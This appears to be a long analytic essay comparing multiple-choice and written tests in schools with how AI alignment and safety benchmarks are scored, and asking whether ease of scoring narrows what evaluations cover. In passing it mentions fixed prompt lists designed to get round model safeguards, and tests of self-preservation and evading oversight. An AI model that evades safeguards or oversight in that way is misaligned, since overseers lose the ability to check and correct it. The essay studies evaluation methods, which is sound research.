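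The journal version of the argument, published by Frederiksen in 1984, describes his work for the US Navy during the Second World War. He studied how well aptitude tests predicted success at a school for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns. Reading tests predicted grades best, and mechanical aptitude tests did worse, which was odd for a mechanical trade. But the instructors mostly lectured, the students studied manuals, and written multiple-choice exams determined the grades.

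Frederiksen and his colleagues introduced practical tests in which students worked on real guns. The instructors complained that the tests were too hard, and the first students did badly. But without being ordered to, the instructors soon cut back on lectures and let students practise on the guns, and performance improved. Mechanical aptitude became a better predictor of grades and reading ability a worse one, as one would expect if the old grades had contained a good deal of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

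This is good evidence that a test can change teaching, because teaching in the same school changed after the new test and moved towards what it required. But the evidence comes from one school, with no comparison group, and from someone who helped design the tests. The practical tests also changed the format and the content at the same time, because a written test can include questions about a gun's breech but can't check whether a sailor can reassemble one.

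### Two biology classes

Stanger-Hall (2012), in *Multiple-Choice Exams*, came closer to isolating the effect of exam format. In spring 2009, one instructor gave two sections of an introductory biology course the same instruction, assignments and study tips. One section, with 282 students in the study, took only multiple-choice exams. The other, with 192, took exams that combined multiple-choice questions with short-answer and other questions that students had to answer in their own words. Students did not know the exam format when they signed up, so those who disliked writing could not choose the multiple-choice section to avoid it.

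Students in the mixed section reported studying more actively, working with the material instead of just rereading it. They also did better on the final exam after Stanger-Hall adjusted for gender and previous grades. On the multiple-choice questions that required higher-level thinking, they scored 64.4%, compared with 59.54% for the other section, according to RealClearScience. Since the other section had practised multiple-choice questions all term, the mixed section's advantage is hard to attribute to familiarity with the format.

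According to Faculty Focus' *Students Studying and Multiple Choice Questions*, the mixed section rated the grading much less fair, and students in both sections objected to the emphasis on thinking skills. One wrote that the instructor should "just teach biology".

The study had hundreds of students but only two sections, and each section was given a single exam format. Any other difference between the sections, such as their size or mix of students, could have contributed to the result. The instructor also knew which section had which format. Students who wrote short answers on the earlier exams may have learned from that practice as well as from studying differently.

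Stanger-Hall kept the teaching the same and found a difference in how students studied. Her experiment therefore supports a related claim about students, while Frederiksen's claim was about teachers. The gunner's mates case is still more direct evidence for his claim, despite its weaker design.

### Was it the format or the stakes?

The national history can't show whether machine-marked tests narrowed the curriculum, because the tests multiplied while schools were also coming under pressure to standardise what they taught. *Lessons From the Past* finds no fixed direction of causality between the two. Often, people first decided that schools were failing, then demanded more uniform tests and more uniform teaching together. If the curriculum narrowed during a decade of heavy testing, the cause could therefore be the tests or whatever made politicians want them.

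Teaching can also narrow towards a test that people mark by hand, if the test matters enough. In 1922, four years before the first SAT, a California teacher told the College Board that its exams "dominate, control, and color the entire policy and practice of the classroom". Those were written exams, marked by the same kind of supervised readers who had agreed so closely in algebra. Brimi reviews similar complaints about modern writing tests, which critics blame for training pupils to write formulaic five-paragraph essays.

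Some evidence suggests that exam format affects how students study. *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills* cites a 1990 study by Nolen and Haladyna in which students expecting a multiple-choice exam took notes on facts and details, while those expecting essays concentrated on main ideas. But *The Greatest Learning Return on Your Pedagogical Investment*, which compared biology classes, found no association between the cognitive level of their exams and gains in higher-order thinking. Most exams in its sample were low-level, so it had little chance of detecting a benefit from higher-level ones. The same paper also cites an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which students who had taken high-level assessments all term did better on both high-level and low-level questions. That experiment tested the effect of question level rather than answer format.

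*Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, a review of written exams in medicine, argues that critics blame the multiple-choice format for poor question-writing, since a well-written multiple-choice question can require reasoning and a poorly written essay question may require only a list. This weakens the case against the format itself more than it weakens Frederiksen's economic argument. If recall questions are quicker to write than questions that require reasoning, a tester short of money will write more of them, and teachers will have reason to prepare pupils for them.

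The evidence that high stakes change teaching is therefore stronger than the evidence that test format has a separate effect. Format probably helps determine what teaching shifts towards, most clearly when a practical skill is tested on paper.

### Developers, models and teachers

AI developers are in roughly the same position as the Navy instructors, because they choose what to train a model on and know which evaluations it will face. If those evaluations score a model on whether its facts are correct but not on whether it admits its mistakes, a developer under pressure to show progress has a reason to spend more effort on facts. This can happen without anyone intending to neglect the rest, just as no one at the gunnery school had to decide that sailors shouldn't touch the guns.

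However, Stanger-Hall's students changed their own study habits because they expected a certain exam, whereas the developer makes most of the choices about what a model learns. A teacher who thinks a test is too narrow can also teach material it doesn't cover. When training uses an automatic score as its reward, each step adjusts the model towards a higher score, with no teacher to broaden the lessons. A narrow test could therefore influence a model more strongly than any test influenced schools. But developers can also train copies of the same model against different tests and compare the results, which would give cleaner evidence than comparing two biology classes.

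Frederiksen's first step depends on written answers being expensive to mark, and with model graders they no longer are. If evaluators still prefer answer keys for short conversations, cost explains that preference much less well than it did for schools in 1955. Long or specialised work is still expensive to evaluate, as the Navy's practical tests were.

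## Do multiple-choice and written-answer tests measure the same thing?

Frederiksen's argument about teaching holds only if multiple-choice tests fail to measure something that written-answer tests do. If the pupils who choose the right answers are also the ones who could have written them, a school may lose little by using the cheaper test. Many psychometricians, researchers who study how to measure abilities, think these are roughly the same pupils, and they have good evidence for ordinary school subjects.

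### Allowing for unreliable marks

The simplest way to compare the formats is to give the same people both kinds of test and correlate the scores. But random error in either score lowers the correlation, and essay scores usually contain a lot of it, so even two tests of the same ability would correlate below 1. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

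Take an invented exam whose multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90 and whose essay section has a reliability of 0.65. Scores on the two sections correlate at 0.70. The corrected correlation is

0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.65) = 0.92

This follows from classical test theory. If the random errors on the two sections are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance between the sections, but they increase each section's standard deviation. Because a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, the errors bring it closer to zero. True scores, meaning scores free of random error, account for only 90% of the variance in one section and 65% in the other. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the true scores instead gives an estimate of how the true scores correlate.

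The errors may not be unrelated. A candidate who sits both sections with a fever will do badly on both, which makes the sections look more alike than they are. The correction also assumes that the reliabilities are right, which is hard to ensure for essays. Estimating reliability by having two people mark the same essay ignores the luck of getting a topic that suits the candidate, so the reliability comes out too high and the correction too small. In the invented exam, an essay reliability of 0.75 would have given a corrected correlation of 0.85, and a reliability of 0.50 would have given 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

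### The case that they do

In *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991) studied the Advanced Placement computer science exam, which American pupils take after a college-level course at school. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many questions by a few underlying abilities. If multiple-choice and free-response questions measured different things, a model with one ability for each format should have fitted the results better than a model with a single ability. The single-ability model was the better choice in both of two random halves of the candidates.

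They suggested that the two kinds of question may have tested overlapping skills, or that a one-year course may not have given pupils enough time to become much better at one skill than another. Programmers with ten years' experience might show a difference that pupils did not.

In *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) looked at the computer science exam and a chemistry exam. They too found that the written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. However, answers to the written questions were more related to each other than that shared proficiency could explain, by a small but statistically significant amount.

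In these exams, the written questions differ from the multiple-choice ones in content as well as format. A cleaner comparison uses the same stem (the question without its answer options) in both versions. For example, one pupil might see "What is 3/4 + 1/8?" with a blank space and another might see it with five possible answers. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) reports that Rodriguez pooled correlations from many studies in a 2003 meta-analysis and found that the average correlation between formats was close to 1 when they shared a stem.

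This is strong evidence that replacing the options with a blank space does not by itself change what a question tests. It is weaker evidence about essays in general, because a question can share a stem with a multiple-choice version only if someone can write sensible options for it, and examiners often set essays because they can't.

Multiple-choice scores also correlate well with outside measures. Schult and Sparfeldt compared German pupils' school grades with their scores on two international tests for children aged about ten, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. Scores from both formats correlated with grades at about 0.5. The correlations for the two formats differed by 0.01 in reading (7,581 pupils) and 0.02 in mathematics (5,111 pupils). In *Comparative Validity of Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items on the Advanced Placement Examination*, a study of 432 biology students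 at 11 colleges, multiple-choice scores appeared to track college grades more closely than essay scores did. Schult and Sparfeldt cite a later comparison that found a similar advantage in biology and American history but none in European history or English language.

College grades may themselves depend on multiple-choice exams, as the gunnery school's did, so they are not a neutral standard for comparing the two kinds of test. Without relying on grades, Wainer and Thissen (1993) reported in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* that multiple-choice scores correlated more highly with written scores than written scores did with each other. The same is true of the invented exam. A second, equivalent essay paper would correlate with the first at 0.65, the essay paper's reliability, while the multiple-choice section correlates with the first at 0.70. A pupil's multiple-choice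 score would therefore predict their next essay mark better than their last essay mark would.

### What it costs to make essays reliable

An examiner can make essay scores more reliable by setting more essays. If a section grows to k times its original length with similar questions, its reliability rises from r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The invented exam would need about 4.8 times as many essays to raise its reliability from 0.65 to 0.90. If the original section takes an hour, candidates would have to write for nearly five. With 100,000 candidates and five minutes of marking for each hour of writing, total marking time would rise from about 8,300 hours to about 40,000. The resulting score would be no more consistent than the one a scanner already produces from the multiple-choice section.

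Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, found that the written parts of the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and US history added little information to the multiple-choice parts. Information here means 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so a test with four times the information has half the standard error. Schult and Sparfeldt report that the chemistry analysis covered 18,462 candidates and found that the multiple-choice questions gave 8 to 19 times as much information per minute as the written ones. Lukhele and colleagues estimated that, for a candidate of average ability, essays would need about 20 times as much exam time as multiple-choice questions to give the same amount of information.

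This ratio varies. In a computerised science test for schools, also cited by Schult and Sparfeldt, multiple choice provided at most twice as much information per minute, and one type of written question did better than multiple choice. In their own analysis of the reading test, multiple choice was more precise for pupils near the average, while written questions were more precise for very weak and very strong readers.

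Testers still have a reason to cut essays when an exam combines both formats. In the invented exam, if both sections have the same spread of scores and count equally, the total has a reliability of 0.87, below the 0.90 for multiple choice alone. The most reliable mixture gives multiple choice about 80% of the weight and reaches only 0.91. A tester who cares only about reliability would make the essays a small part of the exam, or drop them and save the money. That would be sensible if the essays measured nothing that multiple choice misses, but we can't tell from the reliability figures whether that's true.

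### Where the formats diverge

The subject makes a difference. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, used corrected correlations between the multiple-choice and written sections of ten Advanced Placement exams:

| Exam | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Physics B | 0.96 |
| European History (two years) | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| World History (two years) | 0.89 and 0.91 |
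| US History | 0.91 |
| English Language (two years) | 0.81 |
| English Literature (two years) | 0.77 and 0.78 |

A correlation of 0.77 means that about 40% of the variance in true scores on one section is unrelated to the other, since 0.77² is 0.59. In physics, about 8% is unrelated. Wang and colleagues also simulated how accurately different scoring models would place candidates on the exam's five-point grade scale. For the 2010 literature exam, a model that treated both sections as measuring one ability got 60.9% of grades right, and a model that allowed for a separate ability in each format got 65.6%. In physics, the gain was a third of a percentage point.

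The English results don't show what the essays add. The essays could measure the ability to build an interpretation of a poem, which is surely part of literature, or the ability to write fluent prose that impresses a tired reader, and they probably measure both. In Messick's terms, the first would mean that the multiple-choice section underrepresents the construct, and the second that the essay scores contain irrelevant variance.

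Answer format does not always affect what verbal questions measure. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders the same mathematical and verbal content in a written format and two multiple-choice formats. They rejected equivalence only for the written test of verbal comprehension. Ward (1982), in *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests*, found that format did not change the pattern of correlations for antonyms or sentence completion. An analogies test that asked for several answers behaved differently, perhaps because people ran out of time. Supplying the opposite of "generous" seems to draw on much the same vocabulary as recognising it in a list. Ward contrasted these short verbal questions with problem-solving tasks, where format had mattered.

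The best-known example of such a task is Formulating Hypotheses, a test that asks for possible explanations of a research finding. *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine-Scorable Forms of a Test* (Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson, 1980) compared a version in which students wrote their own hypotheses with one that a machine could score. According to an earlier report of the work, *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test* (Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward, 1978), 172 final-year psychology students who said they planned to go to graduate school answered six free-response problems and then eight machine-scorable ones. They also took other tests of reasoning, knowledge, personality and the ability to produce many ideas. The researchers scored the hypotheses for quality, number and how many were unusual.

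Even after correction for unreliability, the correlations between corresponding scores were too low for the two versions to count as parallel, and they were particularly low for the number of hypotheses. In both versions, the quality scores were related to reasoning, mental flexibility and knowledge of psychology, as were scores on the GRE, the standard admissions test for American graduate schools. But only the number of hypotheses that students wrote themselves was related to divergent production, or coming up with many different ideas. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the free-response version would measure something the GRE did not, while the machine-scorable version would add little.

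That is close to a direct demonstration of construct underrepresentation, because the lost facet can be named and measured with other tests. But the students were a fairly uniform group, which tends to lower correlations, and they all took the written problems first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the versions differently. The number of hypotheses students wrote was also related to anxiety and maladjustment. Some of the additional information may therefore reflect worry about leaving a page blank, which a graduate school presumably does not want to select for.

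Eight years after the journal article, the test still had no practical scoring method. In *A New Look at Formulating Hypotheses Items*, Carlson and Ward (1988) listed the cost of scoring as one of two major issues to settle before anyone could use the questions operationally, and they tried to reduce that cost by delivering and scoring the questions on a computer. A design record like this can link a gap in what tests cover to the expense of marking, although this one concerns only one test and the other issue was how to assign the marks.

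### Finding out what a pupil got wrong

A teacher often wants to know why a pupil fails at fractions, rather than how the pupil compares with others. A pupil who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the tops and bottoms separately. A teacher who knows this can correct the pupil's rule, which is more useful than setting another page of sums.

Birenbaum and Tatsuoka (1987), in *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, tested how well each format reveals such faulty rules. They gave 285 eighth-graders at one school the same 38 questions on adding fractions; 148 wrote their answers and 137 chose from options. They took the five wrong options for each question from the errors that pupils made most often in a written pilot test.

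The two tests were equally good by the usual standards, with reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 and no significant difference in the average number of correct answers, but the wrong answers differed a great deal. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka compared each pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers with the patterns that particular misunderstandings would produce. They could match 84.5% of the written patterns to a misunderstanding that made sense, but only 63.5% of the multiple-choice patterns. The written results also separated questions with equal denominators from those with unequal ones, an important distinction in learning fractions, more clearly than the multiple-choice results did.

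Pupils who chose from options made a wider variety of errors, even though their test could detect only 20 kinds, compared with 69 for the written test. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka think that pupils given options judged which answer looked right instead of carrying out the whole calculation. Because each wrong option was a mistake a pupil might plausibly make, unsure pupils switched between several of them instead of applying one faulty rule throughout. Another possible explanation is that pupils whose own wrong answer was not listed had to pick a different one.

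If that explanation is right, the options not only hid some of the pupils' misunderstandings but also changed what the pupils were doing. The multiple-choice test still recorded success at fractions about as well as the written test, since a pupil who can do the sum doesn't need to look through the options for an answer.

The two groups came from successive school years, so the researchers did not assign pupils to formats at random. A different teacher or a change in the lessons could have contributed to the result. But a change in teaching would be unlikely to make the errors much less systematic without also changing the average score.

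### The same ranking from different facets

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different tasks and used the scores for different purposes. The formats agree most when a test covers basic knowledge or routine skills and the aim is to rank people, and least when people have to generate ideas or when someone wants to diagnose errors. Frederiksen had similarly distinguished basic skills from complex problem-solving. The literature exams do not fit this distinction neatly. Hutson, Schmauder and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for Use of Multiple-Choice Questions*, argue that the format is not inherently valid or invalid, and that its value depends partly on how well the questions represent the construct.

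A high correlation between formats doesn't show that both represent the tested skill well. In the reading test that Schult and Sparfeldt analysed, only 6 of the 34 questions intended to test whether children could interpret and integrate ideas were multiple choice, compared with 48 of the 74 on finding explicit information and making simple inferences. The two formats therefore sampled reading skills in quite different proportions, yet they predicted school grades equally well. Children who are good at finding a fact in a story are mostly good at interpreting the story too, because both abilities grow with practice, vocabulary and general ability. Wang and colleagues expect high correlations between formats for this sort of reason, even if each format also measures something of its own.

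The way tests are built can add to the agreement. Schult and Sparfeldt note that developers of large assessments often discard questions that fit poorly with the rest during pretesting. This makes the total score easier to interpret, but a question can fit poorly either because it is badly written or because it measures a facet that the others don't. If developers discard both kinds, scores on the remaining questions will correlate whatever their format.

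Correlations also don't measure the overall level of performance. Schult and Sparfeldt cite experiments in language and economics in which the formats appeared interchangeable as measures of one ability, though multiple-choice questions tended to be easier. Suppose every pupil in a class scores 30 points lower when writing proofs than when choosing among them. The correlation between the formats is 1, so a teacher could use either test to decide who needs the most help. But if the best pupil scores 35 on the multiple-choice test and so 5 on the written one, the teacher can't conclude from the correlation that anyone in the class can write a proof.

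An evaluator deciding whether to release an AI model usually needs to know its absolute level of performance, not just its rank. If a model seldom admits its mistakes, the fact that it admits more of them than its rivals is little reassurance. The correlations found in schools also may not hold for AI, because they come from people who learned to recognise and produce answers in the same lessons. As in the two-facet model of honesty, the agreement depends on the facets having developed together.

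## How far does ease of scoring decide what alignment evaluations cover?

Two research teams have reviewed several hundred published AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and recorded what each one tests and how. Most of these benchmarks rely on simple scores, as school tests did once machines could mark them. It is harder to show that simple scoring caused the gaps in what the benchmarks cover, because several other factors would leave similar gaps.

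### Two reviews of published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445, which they coded for how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its phenomenon. These are the shares that used each way of scoring:

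| Scoring method | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Match with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model grader | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Although easy scoring makes precise comparisons practical, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

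The figures are also weak evidence that some benchmarks score only a small part of what a rich response contains. Free text was the most common response format, at 46.4%. Even if every benchmark that used a model grader or human ratings applied them to free text, at least 16% of all benchmarks collected free text and scored it some other way. That may be adequate for a maths problem with one final answer or a program that has to pass a software test, but it would be much less adequate for advice. The percentages don't separate these cases.

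Only 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36) concerned alignment, so the percentages mostly describe tests of reasoning, coding and other abilities. They also stop at 2024, and model graders have improved since then.

The second review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is closer to the subject. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks, using a broad definition of safety that includes bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They collected papers from conferences and preprints and coded them in batches, and a second author checked each paper. After 160 benchmarks, new batches had stopped revealing new patterns, and they coded another 50 to confirm this.

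Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 evaluations (81%) test only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In 166 (79%), the main or only score is a proportion of passes or failures, and 143 (68%) rely on single exchanges. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. That seems right, because sampling until no new patterns appear is a poor way to estimate how common each practice is, though it is a good way to find the range of practices.

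None of these percentages directly measures automatic gradability, because a human judge can also record a pass or a fail, a person working from a checklist also tests only predefined risks, and a program can check the outcome of a fifty-turn conversation. A pass-or-fail rate does omit severity, since a mild insult and detailed help with a crime each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues write that the usual prompts are "optimized for ease of measurement", but that is their interpretation of the pattern, and their coding did not test it.

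A smaller study, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), found an even more lopsided distribution. It used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the risk categories of the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But Prandi and colleagues chose the benchmarks themselves, and four of the six, including MMLU, are general tests of knowledge and reasoning that were not designed to measure these risks. All six also have stored answers, so without a comparison group of tests graded by people or models, the study can't show why coverage is narrow.

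*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) suggests that evaluations can cover much more when a model does the grading. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 alignment behaviours, including self-preservation, and compared the model grader's scores with those of human judges.

### Published benchmarks and private tests

Companies may test for things that published benchmarks don't cover. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry developers said their companies based important decisions on internal evaluation systems, which draw on adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. One described these systems as an ecosystem that constantly adapts, in contrast to the static benchmarks published in journals.

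This seriously limits what we can learn from the two reviews about pre-release testing. Companies do still use published benchmarks publicly, though. Prandi and colleagues went through the documentation of five large developers and found that all five had used MMLU and two had used BBQ, a test of social bias. Li and colleagues note that companies rarely share their internal tests or open them to outside scrutiny, so outsiders can't tell whether these tests fill the gaps or repeat them. The interview sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it mostly through their own contacts and social media.

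### Tasks that designers dropped or rebuilt

Some papers describe which tasks their designers gave up or changed, and they provide the most direct evidence that scoring affects coverage.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of about 1,500 professional tasks for AI agents, with help from more than 250 experts. They admit a task only if a program can check the output or an unambiguous rubric can be tied to something observable. They consider "design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable, for example, because it has no objective target. They suggest asking the agent to reproduce an existing role-playing game instead, so that a program can compare the maps, characters and events with those of the original.

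The revised task is much easier to score, but the alteration narrows what it measures, because the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good game. Sun and colleagues also reject any task whose only proposed scoring method is asking a model whether the result looks correct, then re-engineer it to produce something checkable. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips or rendered scenes, still need a model grader. The grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and code adds up the answers.

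*Agents' Last Exam* has a good reason for its rules. A model grading a spreadsheet on general impression could easily miss a wrong figure in one cell. Automatic scoring may also have helped the benchmark cover more kinds of work. By the paper's count, it covers all 55 industries on a list drawn up for the paper, compared with 16 and 14 for two similar benchmarks that human experts grade. That list favours the benchmark, but the comparison still suggests that automatic scoring can widen the range of fields a test covers even while it narrows the work within each field.

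*TheAgentCompany* (2024) gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company. The paper describes the tasks as "generally on the more straightforward side" because programs and test cases have to be able to evaluate them. It leaves out more creative work, such as brainstorming new products or designing system architecture. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of why agents fail at coding tasks, excluded building user interfaces because the results are hard to assess automatically. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) makes ease of validation one of its three design principles, alongside realism and difficulty, and requires answers that do not change over time.

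Designers sometimes redefine what a task measures instead of dropping it. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find an unusual but workable use for an object, and marks each answer against a single stored solution. The paper calls this a narrower and more operational notion of creativity, and defends the single solution as a deliberate choice that keeps the test systematic and easy to audit. Readers who see only the benchmark's name on a chart may not realize that the score reflects this narrower definition.

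Tasks that are all scored by a program can be simple for reasons other than scoring. One of the task suites in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) scores all 97 of its tasks automatically, and these tasks require much less background knowledge than work in the middle of a real project usually does. The paper explains that the designers wanted separate pieces of work that someone could reliably finish within a time limit, and using human graders would not have changed that.

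These examples show that the need for automatic scoring has led designers to drop or change particular tasks, but not how often this happens. Papers that mention such decisions are not a random sample, and nobody records the tasks that designers never proposed. The examples are also all capability tests, and there is less evidence about alignment tests. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, describes its automated scoring as practical but prone to missing nuanced harm and implicit bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) included an alignment benchmark only if it, or a faithful proxy for it, would run in about 30 minutes, but that limit applied to total running time, not just scoring.

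The pressure to test what is easy to score could well be stronger for alignment. A program can test a finished user interface by clicking its buttons, but it may have nothing comparable to check when a model doesn't mention a doubt. However, alignment researchers can use models to grade such cases, as *Pressure Reveals Character* did, and so avoid the choice that arose in designing *TheAgentCompany*.

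### What happens to disputed questions

An answer key is hard to write when people disagree about the right answers. Some of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed treated disagreement between raters as a fault to remove. One, who worked on mental health, had organised group discussions and several rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Another called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". Others regarded disagreement as information about a contested concept. One pointed out that people in a Western country may recognise different stereotypes from people elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views instead of enforcing a single correct one.

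The first view can lead a developer to discard questions that raters disagree on. Suppose annotators must label 1,000 replies as harmful or harmless. On 800 of them, 98% of people would give the same label. The other 200 are borderline, and people split 60 to 40. The developer asks three random annotators about each reply and keeps it only if all three agree.

If a proportion p of people would choose one label, the chance that three annotators agree is

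p³ + (1 − p)³

About 753 of the clear replies (94%) and 56 of the borderline ones (28%) remain, so the borderline share falls from 20% to 7%. About 13 of those 56 will carry the minority's label, because all three people chosen to label them happened to come from the 40%. In the finished test, those labels count as certain, and nothing shows that the replies were disputed.

Filtering out borderline cases makes models look better than they are if they mostly go wrong on those cases. It also makes the test look more reliable, because annotators agree more often on the cases that remain.

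Many disputed questions should be removed. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Urdu, started with 17,565 exam questions and excluded 3,106, about half of them because two annotators chose different answers. Disagreement on a factual question often means that someone is mistaken or the question is badly worded. But annotators may disagree about whether a joke demeans a minority even when both understand the question. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests safety and cultural sensitivity country by country, discards an item if either of two native speakers rejects it on any of several criteria, including harmfulness. More than 90% of items pass each criterion with both annotators, so the losses may be modest, but this rule would remove items whose harm only some people recognise.

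Other developers keep nearly all their items. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, found inconsistent labels on 57 of 1,500 items. A senior researcher removed the 21 that did not address the intended risk and flagged but kept the other 36, which were only ambiguous. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice risks, retained 243 of 251 sampled items, including 67 with only a majority label and 11 that had ended in a tie. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases but recorded their final labels separately from the original ones, so readers can still see where the annotators disagreed.

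Some evidence also suggests that filtering need not leave only easy items. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for automatic evaluators of agents, compared human annotators' confidence in the response pairs that its filter kept and removed. Filtering raised agreement, but annotators were no more confident about the pairs it kept than about those it removed. Average confidence in the kept pairs was 1.51 on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). The comparison was small, with as few as 10 pairs removed at one stage, and could have missed a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2.

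A program can compare a model's answers with the spread of human ratings as easily as with a single label, so automatic scoring does not require raters to agree. Bean and colleagues recommend scores that preserve this variation. Yu and colleagues go further and argue that systematic disagreement between demographic groups about harm is itself a finding, because it shows whose values the benchmark favours. Discarding disputed items is therefore a choice, though ease of scoring makes it tempting.

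### Other explanations for the gaps

Vague definitions are probably the most serious rival explanation. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measure, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% to have contested definitions. They say alignment benchmarks often have this problem, and give "harmlessness" as their example. Only 38% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A team that has not decided what harmlessness includes will overlook parts of it however it scores the responses. If this is the main cause, clearer definitions should widen coverage even if scoring gets no easier.

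Copying is another explanation for the gap in coverage. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and that 12.3% took their tasks only from readily available datasets. A new benchmark inherits the omissions of whatever it copies. Copying may also prolong the influence of scoring costs, because a dataset built around an answer key when nothing else was affordable can stay in use long after model graders have become cheap. In that case, scoring costs would explain how the gap began, and copying would explain why it persists.

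The time and money needed to run a test, apart from scoring it, could alone explain why most safety benchmarks use single exchanges. A model answers a single question in seconds, but one attempt at a task in *Agents' Last Exam* takes from tens of minutes to hours and costs $3 to $10 on average. Some of the preference for single exchanges may also be habit. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, lists habitual one-time testing among the field's problems.

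Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, emphasise incentives. A model that tops a leaderboard brings its developer prestige, citations and trust, so researchers and companies have reason to work on whatever the leaderboard measures. Once a benchmark becomes standard, people keep using it despite known flaws. The paper's example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of hateful and toxic language that relies on an automatic scoring service and has become the accepted standard for toxicity. Leaderboards need comparable numbers, and automatic scoring is the easiest way to produce them, so this rival cause also works partly through ease of scoring. Branford and Kraft argue from cases and do not measure how much incentives affect coverage.

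The interviews give some evidence that incentives matter. Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publication. Another had planned to, but lost motivation after hearing nothing about whether anyone used it. If nobody rewards maintenance, developers are unlikely to fill gaps in the first version later, however easy the missing items would be to score.

Developers may also avoid contested judgements because they do not want to defend them. If a benchmark marks a model down for its advice about abortion or religion, people may ask who decided on the right answer, but few will object to a question about the boiling point of water. Li and colleagues show that agreement about harm is hard to get, which makes this motive plausible, but none of the developers they quote describes dropping a topic out of fear of criticism. Model graders offer a way to separate this motive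 from cost, because they make advice on divisive subjects cheap to score. Someone still has to write the rubric, so if fear of criticism matters most, evaluators will keep avoiding those subjects.

Statements by the designers of agent benchmarks are enough to conclude that ease of scoring has narrowed some of those tests. It is reasonable to infer that it has also narrowed alignment benchmarks, since their developers work under similar budgets and the behaviour is often harder to check. How much of the gap in coverage it explains is unknown, and the right remedy depends on the answer. If the cost of scoring is the main cause, better model graders should fill much of the gap without further effort. If the main causes are undefined concepts and copied datasets, the questions could stay just as narrow even with excellent graders.

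## Do models look equally aligned when they choose, write and act?

If a model behaved the same way whatever form its answer took, a developer could use a multiple-choice test to predict what it would write to a user or do with access to a company's files. Tests that a program can score would then miss little. Pupils often rank similarly on multiple-choice and written tests of ordinary school subjects, but they learned to recognise and produce answers in the same lessons. A language model's safety training may cover one kind of answer much more thoroughly than another.

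### Picking a side and writing about it

Some of the early evidence comes from political questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one for 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% refused to answer. The test can't score a balanced reply, even though many developers would consider it the right response to a political question.

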